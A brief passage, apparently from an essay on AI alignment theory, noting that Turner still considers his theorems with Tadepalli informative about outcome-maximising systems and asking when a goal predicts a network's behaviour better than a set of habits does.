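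Turner also still thinks his theorems with Tadepalli are informative about systems that choose actions based on outcomes such as how many diamonds or paperclips result. If a network has become such a system, a prior over goals can describe our uncertainty about what it counts. For other networks, we first need to establish whether a goal predicts their behaviour on varied tasks more easily than a collection of habits does.
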